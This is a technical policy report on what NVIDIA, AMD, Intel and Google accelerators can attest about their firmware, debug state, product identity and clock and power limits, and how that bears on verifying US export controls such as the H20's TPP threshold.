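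The signature, certificates and nonce were valid, and the driver and VBIOS versions were as expected. Further reboots did not help, but stopping the virtual machine completely and starting it again did. The verifier's output labelled record 9 only as "Firmware", and lripoll96 asked NVIDIA what the record measures.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the mismatch as a known issue and recommends the same full stop and restart. It says Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix but does not give a cause. The pattern looks much more like an ordinary bug, in which the GPU keeps some state through a reboot but loses it in a full stop, than like tampering. A repeated wrong hash does not rule out tampering, though, since the same malicious firmware would produce the same hash every time.

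Someone enforcing a governance rule would have to decide how to handle such failures. If one restart in a thousand caused a mismatch, an operator restarting 10,000 GPUs would produce about ten false alarms. Treating each as a violation would quickly discredit the system, but ignoring them would give a dishonest owner an excuse. A reasonable procedure might require a full power cycle and a new report, followed by an inspection if the mismatch persists. The inspector would still need NVIDIA to explain what the record measures.

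The failing report from lripoll96 also left both secure boot and debug status blank, which the user attributed to a bug that NVIDIA already knew about. A verifier that rejects only GPUs with debugging "enabled" would accept a blank status, so the rule should require the word "disabled".

### A network card that names its measurements

NVIDIA gives much more detail about its ConnectX-8, a card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. The current version of NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* defines 51 numbered entries, 31 of them reserved. The main ones are:

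| Entries | What the card signs | Form | Published reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 11 | Firmware for the security and network controllers | Hash | Yes |
| 3–6 | Firmware configuration, with separate entries for NVIDIA's part and the server maker's | Hash | Yes |
| 7, 8 | Firmware version numbers | Raw | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Security version numbers | Raw | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | Hash | Yes |
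| 13 | "Instance-based" hardware configuration | Hash | No |
| 14 | Debug tokens, now and since the last reset | Raw | Yes, all clear |
| 17, 51 | Manufacturer and device type | Raw | Yes |
| 18 | Minimum security versions | Raw | No |

If entry 4 doesn't match on one of these cards, the server maker's configuration of the network controller has changed, and the verifier can ask that company about it. A mismatch in entry 11 would be more serious, because it would mean that the network firmware itself differs from the approved build.

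The name "firmware configuration" doesn't show whether a limit on a port's speed is included, and the documentation does not list what the four configuration hashes cover. For the card, though, an outsider at least knows where to start looking.

The list has also grown. Version 1.2.0 of the documentation assigned entry 14, which was reserved in version 1.1.0, to debug tokens, and version 1.3.0 added the minimum security versions in entry 18. NVIDIA can evidently add facts to a signed report as its products develop, so it could later add the power-limit entry that GPUs now lack. NVIDIA supports attestation on several other network devices, including the ConnectX-7, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink6 switch, and its *ConnectX-9 Measurements* uses the same kind of table.

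### Why other limits depend on the firmware

Gu and colleagues reconstructed how a Hopper GPU starts. A small security processor boots first, using code in read-only memory to authenticate its own firmware. The host's driver then passes the GPU two more pieces of firmware, a short loader and a much larger resource manager. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the loader. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks it as well, and starts it. The resource manager then initialises the GPU and allocates its resources.

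This chain prevents an owner from running homemade firmware, which matters because firmware alone enforces many other limits. Suppose NVIDIA released firmware that rejected any power limit above 500 watts. That ceiling would be a locked setting while the chip ran that firmware. The firmware's hash would cover the ceiling indirectly, because an owner who wanted 700 watts would have to load different firmware, which would change the hash.

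The firmware hash would cover the maximum power limit but not the current one. An owner could change the limit between 300 and 500 watts without affecting the report. If the firmware read the maximum from a separate configuration flag, the hash would cover only the code that reads the flag, so the flag would need its own measurement.

Modified firmware could report the hashes of approved firmware, but it would not have the attestation key that belongs with them. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU derives this key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of certain firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. The key's certificate carries a firmware identifier, and one of NVIDIA's 22 checks compares that identifier with the report.

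All of this depends on the keys staying secret, and Gu and colleagues note that the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip.

### Version numbers, hashes and rollback

A version number is a label the manufacturer puts in the firmware. Someone could change the code without changing the label, but the hash would change. The version claims are therefore reliable only if the hashes match the reference values. In the Google Cloud case, both version numbers were as expected, but a firmware hash was wrong.

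Version numbers have the advantage of being ordered, so a rule can require "version 1.8 or later". A hash does not show whether one build is newer than another, but the verifier still needs it to confirm that the reported version number is correct.

Requiring a recent version matters because old firmware keeps its valid signature. Suppose version 5 has a flaw that lets the owner bypass a power ceiling, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 6. An owner who reinstalls version 5 gets the flaw back, and version 5 still passes the chip's signature check because the manufacturer signed it.

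Rollback protection closes this gap. The manufacturer gives each release a security version number, which goes up only when a release fixes something serious. The chip stores a minimum security version and refuses to load firmware below it. If the minimum is kept in fuses, nobody can lower it. The ConnectX-8 signs both numbers, so a verifier can see which security version the card is running and which older ones it would still accept.

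NVIDIA's GPU claims contain neither number. The closest thing to a published limit is in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. For users of the confidential-computing features on HGX Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU server platform, rollback to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported" after they install 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help customers who install it, a difference that matters a great deal for governance.

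A verifier can see the VBIOS version, so it can partly make up for this by setting its own minimum. According to NVIDIA (2025), HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 corresponds to VBIOS versions beginning 96.00.D9. That was also the minimum for an H100 in the single-GPU confidential mode of the August 2025 release; the H20 and H800 have different minimums. The GPU that lripoll96 rented in early 2026 had VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01. If these hexadecimal numbers rise over time, its firmware was older than the minimum. The GPU still passed attestation after every full restart. A match means that NVIDIA published reference values for that firmware, which may still be old.

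NVIDIA signs each file of reference values. It can flag a release that it no longer trusts by revoking the certificate behind the signature or putting it on hold, in which case the claims include a warning. This flagging happens at the verifier and does not stop the chip from running the old firmware.

The GPU derives its attestation key from measurements of its firmware, which limits the damage from flaws in old versions. If an owner exploits a flaw in version 5 and extracts the key, that key should not be valid for version 6. But the measurements used cover only some of the firmware, so two releases that differ only in the rest may share a key. A flaw in the older release could then undermine reports from the newer one.

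Rollback protection also has a use in governance that NVIDIA did not need to consider. If a future release introduced a power ceiling, every earlier release would lack it but still have a valid signature. To stop users from avoiding the ceiling by installing an earlier release, NVIDIA would have to raise the minimum version for a reason unrelated to security. CNAS's proposal that chips refuse to operate without up-to-date firmware would require something like this.

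### Debug status

Engineers use debug features to pause a processor, read its memory or change values while it runs. Someone could also use them to alter a limit after the firmware has loaded, and the hash the chip recorded beforehand would still match. A verifier should therefore check debug status before relying on any other claim.

On the ConnectX-8, debugging requires a token. Entry 14 covers three kinds, including one for customer support and one for debug firmware. For each kind, the card signs two bits that show whether the token is in use now and whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. Another entry, with details of the debug token configuration, includes the card's identifier and a nonce. This suggests that a token works on only one card, so a leaked token would not enable debugging on every ConnectX-8 in a data centre.

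However, a reset clears the history, so an owner could apply a token, use it and restart the card before the next report. The SPDM flag that records invasive debugging since manufacture would reveal this, but the two bits in entry 14 cover only the time since the last reset. The GPU claim provides even less history because it reports only "enabled" or "disabled".

NVIDIA's GPUs also have a developer mode for confidential computing, which the release notes call devtools. A GPU that starts in this mode can accept work immediately, while one in the full mode waits until someone marks it as ready. NVIDIA says attestation will identify GPUs in devtools mode and fail them, which is also the right result for governance.

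### The kernel driver and the host's processor

The driver version is the easiest of the nine claims to misread. The reference values for a driver release are hashes of the firmware files that the release supplies for the GPU's control processors. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the developer whose modified kernel driver passed attestation had assumed they were hashes of the kernel driver. So a driver version such as "590.48.01" is good evidence of which firmware the GPU is running but very weak evidence about the code on the host.

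CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reached the same conclusion. CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested an H100 in a virtual machine on Google Cloud and warned that a malicious driver could interfere while the host and GPU set up their encrypted connection. It recommended verifying the driver through the host's processor.

The test used Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the machine hosting it can't read the contents. The processor can also sign a report about the virtual machine. The report includes a hash of the firmware the virtual machine started with and four registers holding running hashes, to which the system can add more components as it boots. CENSUS built a file containing the operating system kernel and its start-up instructions, calculated in advance the value that one register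 should hold, and found that value in the signed report.

The kernel driver is usually a separate file, so measuring the kernel doesn't automatically cover it. CENSUS names two Linux features that would help. IMA can hash files as the system loads them, and dm-verity checks every block of a disk against a single root hash. If the measured start-up instructions include that root hash, the processor's report indirectly covers the entire disk, including the driver.

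Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, a simpler method that allows only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor. This would have blocked the developer's modified driver. A remote verifier would still need evidence that Secure Boot was on, and that evidence also has to come from the host's processor. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a third approach, in which the driver runs only inside the protected virtual machine and the operator must register a hash of the machine's whole disk image before a separate service will release the keys for production use.

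The main benefit for governance would be better evidence about settings the GPU doesn't sign, such as clock speed. If a signed report showed that an approved driver and an approved monitoring tool were running in a protected virtual machine, the tool's readings would be far more credible. But the owner would have to accept approved system software on every server and run its training inside protected virtual machines, which AI developers may well resist.

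The verifier must also know that the two reports come from the same machine. Otherwise, an owner could run an approved system on one server and forward the GPU's part of the request to a compliant GPU in another. CENSUS linked its reports manually by having its server create a certificate, put the certificate's hash in the processor's signed report, and then carry out the GPU's attestation over a connection secured by that certificate. This shows that the same protected virtual machine handled both steps, but the verifier still has to trust the software inside that machine to query the machine's own GPU.

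Intel now offers a combined report on the processor and GPU, and prefers it to checking the GPU alone. Its service verifies the processor's evidence and normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Customers can have a local verifier check the GPU instead, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. In a conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components to prevent relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve. They are now extending attestation to racks with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches, which have many more components to bind.

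Verifying the host means trusting more companies. CENSUS could not reproduce the hash of Intel's TDX software from any public source, so it had to accept the published value. Google provides a signed copy of the virtual machine's firmware but not the source code. An American export-control office might be comfortable relying on Intel, Google and NVIDIA, but China would have little reason to trust them if the reports were meant to verify a treaty.

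### AMD, Intel and Google

We found no comparable field list for AMD's accelerators. In a 2025 datasheet for the MI350X, AMD advertises secure boot and an attestation feature that confirms the GPU is authentic. The feature uses DICE, an industry scheme for deriving a device's keys from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, much as NVIDIA derives its attestation key. For the newer MI455X, AMD (2026) adds support for SPDM and a protected mode for confidential data. But SPDM lets the manufacturer define most of the measurement slots, and AMD's description of these security features does not list the individual measurements.

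Intel's documentation covers only NVIDIA's GPUs, so it leaves open what Intel's own Gaudi accelerators can sign.

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and extended its Titanium security architecture to them with the sixth generation, Trillium. It did this to support Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' private data in Google's data centres. The trusted machines run only software that has passed attestation, and they verify one another before exchanging data. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed the service, including the hardened TPU platform. The review took ten consultants a total of 100 working days.

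Google uses these checks to control which software handles private data, so they don't necessarily give an outsider a signed list of the TPU's settings. Customers who want attestation for their own work seem to get NVIDIA hardware instead. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's latest confidential-computing products, and the only accelerators it mentions are NVIDIA GPUs.

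## Product identity and enabled features

NVIDIA's GPUs sign a report of their hardware model, but the report doesn't include how many of their compute units work or how fast those units can run. This omission matters because chips of the same model may not keep the same features for life. Some limits are permanent, but others depend on firmware or a driver, and Intel has sold processors whose owners could buy extra features later.

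### One design, several products

A large AI GPU has over a hundred nearly identical compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, and few dies leave the factory with all of them working. The manufacturer disables the faulty units, plus some good ones if necessary, so that every chip sold under one name has the same number enabled. GH100, the die in NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, has 144 units in its full design, but the fastest H100s have 132 enabled. CSET points out in a guide to the 2023 export rules that manufacturers often cut performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die can have a higher TPP than the finished chip.

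A manufacturer can also slow the units down or switch off a number format. Switching off a format can leave TPP unchanged, because TPP is based on whichever format gives the highest result. An H100 gets the same TPP from 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, so without 8-bit arithmetic its top speed would halve but its TPP would still be 15,832.

Removing 4-bit arithmetic from the B300, a Blackwell GPU, would cut its total processing performance (TPP) by a third. The B300's 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as its 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. TPP is based on speed multiplied by bit length, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 for the 4-bit format and 1 × 8 = 8 for the 8-bit one. Removing 4-bit arithmetic might have had little effect on training in December 2025, when IFP knew of no frontier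 developer that used the extra 4-bit speed to train large models.

How durable any of these cuts is depends on where the manufacturer enforces it:

| Where the limit sits | Who could lift it | Would the signed report change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Nobody, if the hardware obeys the fuse directly | The question doesn't arise |
| Signed firmware | The manufacturer, by signing a version without the limit; after that, any owner who can install it | Yes, the firmware's version and hash change |
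| Kernel driver | An owner who modifies the driver | No, because the GPU doesn't measure the kernel driver |

### The H20

NVIDIA made the H20 for China after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Its specifications appear in Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, and can be set beside NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100. Without the speed-up for patterned zeros, which TPP leaves out, the H100 does half of the advertised 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the two scores are

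$$\text{H100: } 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832 \qquad\qquad \text{H20: } 296 \times 8 = 2{,}368$$

| | H100 (SXM version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 1,979 | 296 |
| 16-bit | 990 | 148 |
| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 44 |
| Ordinary 64-bit | 34 | 1 |
| Compute units | 132 | 78 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

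The densities come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). A data-centre chip with the H20's density comes under entry 3A090 at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is 32 points below that. Each of its 78 compute units contributes about 30 points. With 79 units the score would be 2,398, still outside the entry, but with 80 it would be 2,429 and the chip would be controlled, even though two extra units would make almost no difference to a training run.

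The missing units explain only part of the gap. An H100 has 1.7 times as many units as an H20 but does 6.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so each H20 unit must be about four times slower at it. NVIDIA seems to have slowed the matrix arithmetic specifically rather than lowered the clock speed, because an H20 unit is slightly faster than an H100 unit on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It cut 64-bit arithmetic even more, by a factor of about 20 per unit, but AI training rarely uses it. All of this assumes that the H20 has 78 units, a number that NVIDIA never disclosed and that Mujtaba took from a benchmark entry.

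NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said publicly how it enforces either cut. BIS announced the rule on 17 October 2023, and by 9 November *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that NVIDIA already had samples and would start mass production within a month. Designing a new chip takes far longer, so NVIDIA must have restricted a die it already had. Fuses are the natural way to remove whole units. Either fuses or signed firmware could plausibly slow the matrix arithmetic.

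The difference matters a lot. If firmware alone slowed the matrix arithmetic, and someone got around it, 78 units at the H100's rate would give

$$15{,}832 \times \frac{78}{132} \approx 9{,}355$$

which is nearly twice the threshold at which BIS controls a chip whatever its density. If fuses enforce the cut, an H20 will always be an H20.

Governments also treat the H20 as a distinct product. By December 2025 exporters needed a licence to send it to China despite its low TPP, as IFP reports, and Chinese regulators had barred its import. Its TPP also doesn't reflect how well it runs large language models. Patel and colleagues put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at this task, probably because its memory is about 19% faster. A report that identified the H20 by name would therefore be useful even to someone who already knew its TPP.

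### How a report could identify the product

The chip name in NVIDIA's reports isn't specific enough to identify the product. In 2025 NVIDIA updated its verifier code to read a chip name from the signed data of Blackwell GPUs. Hopper GPUs don't supply that field, so the code assumes "GH100" when it looks up their reference values. The H100, H200, H800 and H20 all use that die, though their TPPs range from 2,368 to 15,832. The new field may not be much more specific, since the "GB100" in Intel's Blackwell sample is also the name of a die. The updated code also reads a "feature flag", but it only distinguishes three confidential-computing modes.

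Firmware numbers are more specific. For the single-GPU confidential mode in its August 2025 release, NVIDIA set these minimum VBIOS versions:

| Product | Minimum VBIOS |
|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H800, the earlier export model with slower links | 96.00.5E.00.02 |

Separate minimum versions suggest that NVIDIA maintains separate firmware for the export models, but a version number is a poor way to identify a product. An example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, 96.00.5E.00.01, differs from the H800's minimum only in its last digit and contains nothing that identifies the product.

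The name of the reference file for that VBIOS is more helpful because it contains three further numbers, 1010, 0200 and 882, before the version. The guide doesn't explain them, but they are probably codes for the board and the chip variant. The verifier finds the file through an identifier in the signed report, so the codes are probably signed too. If so, NVIDIA could let verifiers tell an H20 from an H100 by publishing what the codes mean, with no change to the chips. NVIDIA already does something like this for network cards. A wiki page from the IETF, the internet standards body, shows a reference file for a ConnectX-7 card, and the file's name includes the part number, MCX713104AC-ADA.

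If the codes come from the VBIOS, they would identify the board's firmware rather than the chip. Suppose an H100 would accept an H20's VBIOS. If that VBIOS enforces the H20's slower arithmetic, the H100 would slow down, and a report identifying it as an H20 would be right about its speed. But if the H20's limits are set in its fuses, the H100 would still run at full speed while being reported as an H20. NVIDIA may well prevent such a swap, but a product code that the chip reads from its own fuses would avoid the problem.

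NVIDIA's GPUs do measure something about their fuses, according to the forum reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the reference-value service similarly lists "Static HW Configurations" among the things that verifiers compare, without itemising them. These measurements are unlikely to include an exact map of the disabled units. Defects fall in different places on different dies, and if any 12 of 144 units could be the disabled ones, the number of possible maps would be

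$$\binom{144}{12} \approx 10^{17}$$

NVIDIA's files can list several acceptable hashes for one record, but not one for every possible combination of disabled units. NVIDIA probably can't use every combination, but those it can use are still far too many to list. A record that verifiers compare could more plausibly cover something that all chips of one product share, such as a product code or the number of working units. If a record does, a "success" result already covers the H20's limits indirectly, and NVIDIA only needs to identify that record.

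### Limits that depend on software

Early in 2021, gamers couldn't find graphics cards because people were buying them to mine cryptocurrency. NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and roughly halve their speed. NVIDIA told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing". According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limit relied on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the VBIOS.

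About a month later, NVIDIA itself partly lifted the limit. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that driver 470.05, a version for developers and Windows testers, lacked part of the throttling code. The card's signature checks worked as intended, but NVIDIA had signed this driver, so the card accepted it. NVIDIA said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but by then people had copies, which did not expire. Some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

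The chip and the VBIOS could confirm that the driver came from NVIDIA, but that doesn't help when NVIDIA's own driver omits the limit. Attestation would have the same weakness, because a release like 470.05 would come with its own reference values, and a data-centre GPU running it could pass. A relying party would need its own list of releases that include the limit, as well as evidence from the host's processor that the kernel driver was unmodified.

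Relying on driver version numbers would have made the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limit harder to verify. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that NVIDIA restored the limit with driver 466.27. A rule requiring "466.27 or later" would have admitted 470.05, an earlier release with a higher number and the only one known to lack the limit.

NVIDIA has since used two approaches to gaming cards for China. The RTX 4090D has 12.8% fewer cores than the RTX 4090, whereas the newer RTX 5090D has as many as the RTX 5090 and the same clock speeds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*. The 5090D's advertised AI performance is nevertheless 29% lower, at 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352, figures that Lilly, in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*, found on NVIDIA's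 own product page. If these are 4-bit rates that include the speed-up for zeros, as is usual for NVIDIA's recent gaming cards, the 5090D's TPP is

$$\frac{2{,}375}{2} \times 4 = 4{,}750$$

That is just under 4,800, where the export rules begin to cover chips not meant for data centres. The RTX 5090 would score 6,704.

It is unclear how NVIDIA enforces the lower rate. Tom's Hardware says a user found that the driver seemed to limit performance about three seconds after detecting AI or mining work, and concludes that NVIDIA relies heavily on the driver, the firmware or both. If so, software alone keeps the card's score under the threshold, and a signed model name would be very weak evidence of that score unless the report also covered the software.

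Removing cores didn't fully solve the problem for the 4090D either. NVIDIA never completely locked the card, and owners raised its clock speed until it performed like an RTX 4090, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*. Because the 4090D has 12.8% fewer cores, matching the 4090 would take a clock about 15% faster. The owners restored no cores, so a signed list of enabled cores would have been accurate but would not have shown the change.

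### Features activated after sale

A manufacturer may also intend to lift a limit later. Intel On Demand allowed this on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could have certain features activated at the factory or buy them afterwards, outright or with metered use. To add a feature later, the owner loaded a licence onto the processor, which authenticated it, stored it in permanent memory and fully activated the feature after a restart.

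The features included accelerators for moving data, balancing network loads and analysing databases held in memory, so none would help much with AI training. Intel also seems to have ended the scheme. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the Xeon 6 line lacks On Demand.

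An AI accelerator with capacity that a licence can unlock after sale would complicate export control. A chip could leave the United States with a TPP of 2,368, and a licence could later raise it to 15,832. Its signed identity wouldn't change, because the chip would keep the same key and fused product code. BIS could avoid the problem by counting the locked capacity from the start, which the words "theoretical peak" seem to support. The manufacturer would then get no export benefit from the lock.

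BIS might still have a reason to accept the lock, because it could approve the lower speed at export and allow the higher one later, for instance after an inspection of the buyer's data centre. An increase in capability would then be legal only if the government had permitted it. A verifier would need signed evidence of which licences were active and a way to match them with the government's approvals.

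Intel's documentation for On Demand includes a file on attestation and another on how to read a "state certificate", which records the licences on a processor. It is therefore realistic to ask a chip designer for a signed list of active features. Such a list is also necessary for a chip that can gain features after manufacture, because a fixed identity cannot show what the owner has bought since.

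### When a signed identity is enough

For an ordinary chip with fused limits, a signed identity can replace a feature list. The verifier can use the product code to look up the TPP and the working units in the manufacturer's specification. The identity must be as specific as "H20", because products built on the "GH100" die have TPPs that differ nearly sevenfold.

The chip's unique identifier could serve the same purpose without a product code. NVIDIA presumably has records of which product each chip became, and it says its attestation service already collects GPUs' identifiers, though it promises to delete them when it no longer needs them. A regulator could send NVIDIA an identifier and ask which product it had sold. This would work for chips already in use, but it wouldn't help a verifier without access to NVIDIA's records. That limitation might be acceptable for US export controls but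 much less so for a treaty.

Either method assumes that every chip matches its specification, and in early 2025 some didn't. TechPowerUp examined a retail RTX 5090 after a reader reported a fault, and found eight of its render output units missing, about 4.5% of the total. These units draw graphics and don't affect AI training, but the card still reached a shop under a name that implied more hardware than it had. If an H20 were mistakenly shipped with extra compute units enabled, just two would put it over an export threshold. TechPowerUp's software got its count through NVIDIA's driver, so even a correct count from such a tool would be unsigned.

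Altered and relabelled boards are harder. The simplest kind is an H100 with an H20's label and paperwork. A signed identity should expose it, because relabelling doesn't change the key in the chip's fuses. But someone has to install the board and power it on first, so the check wouldn't help customs officers looking at a sealed crate. A counterfeit chip with no valid key would fail attestation.

Rebuilt boards fall in between. Demand in China for older A100 and H100 cards has surged as firms strip them down and turn them into custom systems for running models, according to a Digitimes report cited by Tom's Hardware. The key moves with the chip, so an H100 on a homemade board would still be recognisable as the same H100. But the VBIOS stays with the board, and a rebuilder who installed a different one would change the version number. A rule that used that number to identify the product could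 then misidentify the chip.

The worst case is a genuine chip with more working hardware than its name implies. Tom's Hardware describes boards sold on China's second-hand market as the "A100 7936SP". They had 124 compute units, while a normal A100 has 108, and one version had 96 GB of memory instead of 80. The 40 GB version kept the normal maximum clock speed, so it should do about 15% more arithmetic than the A100 it resembled. The chips' origin is unclear, but they may have left the supply chain before NVIDIA disabled the hardware it usually does, which would fit CSET's point that a die can have a higher TPP than the finished product.

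The A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential-computing feature, so these boards show a possible problem for attestation rather than test it. A Hopper chip in the same condition might hold a valid key and run approved firmware. If it also reported the standard product's identity, a verifier would look up 108 units when 124 were running. A signed count of working units would reveal the difference, provided the firmware read the count from the hardware rather than from a table for that model.

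The count would still not show a cut like the H20's, which mostly lowers each unit's throughput. To show that, the report would also need the maximum matrix-multiplication rate per unit for each number format. NVIDIA could sign both figures without revealing which units are defective, and they would never change on a properly fused chip.

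## Clock speeds, power limits and memory speed

A chip's computing speed depends on how many of its compute units work, how many operations each does per cycle, and how many cycles the chip runs per second. An administrator can change the last of these, the clock speed, with one command, and none of NVIDIA's GPU claims would show the change. Memory speed is much harder to change, but it matters more for some kinds of work.

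### Peak compute from three factors

A chip's peak rate is a product:

$$R = \text{compute units} \times \text{operations per unit per cycle} \times \text{clock frequency}$$

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper by NVIDIA engineers, put each H100 unit at 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit matrices. The H100 has 132 units, and its matrix hardware runs at up to 1.83 gigahertz (billion cycles per second), so

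$$132 \times 4{,}096 \times (1.83 \times 10^{9}) \approx 9.89 \times 10^{14}$$

or 989 trillion operations per second. That agrees with the datasheet, after halving its figure to remove the speed-up for patterned zeros.

NVIDIA's architecture paper for the H100 supports the first two factors, listing 132 units for the chip. For the older A100, it lists 108 units, a clock of 1.41 gigahertz and 312 trillion operations per second, which works out to 2,048 operations per unit per cycle. Each H100 unit does twice as many, or 4,096. But NVIDIA published the paper before settling the H100's clock, so it gives no frequency and only a provisional figure of 1,000 trillion operations per second.

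The H100 also has a second, higher clock limit. Its ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs at 256 operations per unit per cycle, so it reaches the datasheet's 67 trillion operations per second only at 1.98 gigahertz. If the matrix hardware could also run at that speed, its peak would be 1,071 trillion operations per second, and the chip's TPP would be about 17,100 instead of 15,832. A signed maximum clock would therefore have to specify which part of the chip it applies to.

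Fuses can fix the number of units, and the H20's matrix arithmetic is slower mostly because each unit does fewer operations per cycle. Only the clock varies during normal operation. A small change in the maximum clock has no legal effect for most chips, but it could for AMD's MI325X. That chip has 304 compute units, each doing 2,048 operations per cycle at up to 2,100 megahertz (MHz), which gives a TPP of about 20,919. The January 2026 rule for China requires a TPP below 21,000, so new firmware that raised the maximum clock by 0.4%, to 2,109 MHz, would put the MI325X over the limit. An H200's clock would have to be about a third faster to reach the limit.

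### How a GPU sets its own clock

Firmware on a GPU constantly adjusts the clock, raising it when there is power and cooling to spare (which NVIDIA calls GPU Boost) and lowering it when either runs short. In *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026), most of the GPUs tested ran 5% to 16% above their advertised boost clock, because the advertised figure is a guaranteed minimum. But on data-centre GPUs, NVIDIA uses "boost clock" and "peak clock" to mean the same thing, so an H100 shouldn't run above its advertised boost clock.

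The textbook formula for the power that a chip uses in switching its transistors is

$$P \approx a\,C\,V^{2} f$$

where *a* is the share of the circuitry that switches in each cycle, *C* its electrical capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock frequency. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed. If voltage rose exactly in step with the clock, power would grow with the cube of the frequency, and a chip on half the power would keep 79% of its speed. Real chips do worse than this, partly because memory and leakage use power whatever the clock is doing.

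An administrator can slow a GPU by capping its clock speed or its power. A clock cap sets a maximum frequency and lowers the peak rate in exact proportion, because each cycle still does the same work. A power cap sets a maximum wattage, and the firmware finds a clock speed that stays within it, which depends on the job. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPU's power draw varied by up to 100 watts depending only on whether the data was constant or random. Random data makes more transistors switch, which raises *a* in the formula.

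Heat can lower the clock further. *Dissecting the NVidia Turing T4 GPU via Microbenchmarking* (2019) describes a test in which a T4 with its clock set to 1,590 MHz multiplied larger and larger matrices. As the matrices grew, the GPU hit its power limit more often and its clock fell further. When the chip reached 85°C, its maximum operating temperature, the clock dropped more sharply. A clock setting is therefore only an upper limit, and a GPU with poor cooling may run well below it.

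### Speed under a power cap

Performance usually falls by less than power does, but not always.

Ujeniya and colleagues tested H100s and H200s at power caps from 200 to 700 watts, in 100-watt steps. They ran each of two small benchmarks 50 times per cap on every GPU, for a total of 800 runs per cap. One benchmark multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers to keep the compute units busy. Its speed rose steeply between 200 and 400 watts, but from 500 watts upwards each extra 100 watts added only about 10%. A GPU capped at 500 watts, 71% of its rated power, therefore ran at about 83% of its full speed. The percentages may differ for AI training, which uses numbers with fewer bits than this benchmark.

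Text generation mostly waits for memory, so a power cap often has no effect on its speed. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) covers caps from 280 to 700 watts. Generating text for one user drew only 150 to 215 watts, less than the lowest cap, and throughput varied by less than 2%. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) similarly reports no slowdown in this kind of work at 400 watts. But generating long outputs for many users at once drew close to 700 watts on some models, and the 280-watt cap cut throughput by up to 44%.

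*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs answered a single reasoning request at about 48 tokens per second under power caps of 600, 500 and 400 watts. Lowering the cap by 25%, from 400 to 300 watts, cut the speed by about two thirds, to roughly 15 tokens per second.

| Work | Cap, as a share of the highest tested | Speed kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit matrix multiplication | 71% | About 83% | Ujeniya and colleagues |
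| Text for one user | 40% | 98% or more | *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* |
| Long texts, large batch | 40% | As little as 56% | *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* |
| One reasoning request | 67% | About 100% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| One reasoning request | 50% | About 32% | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |

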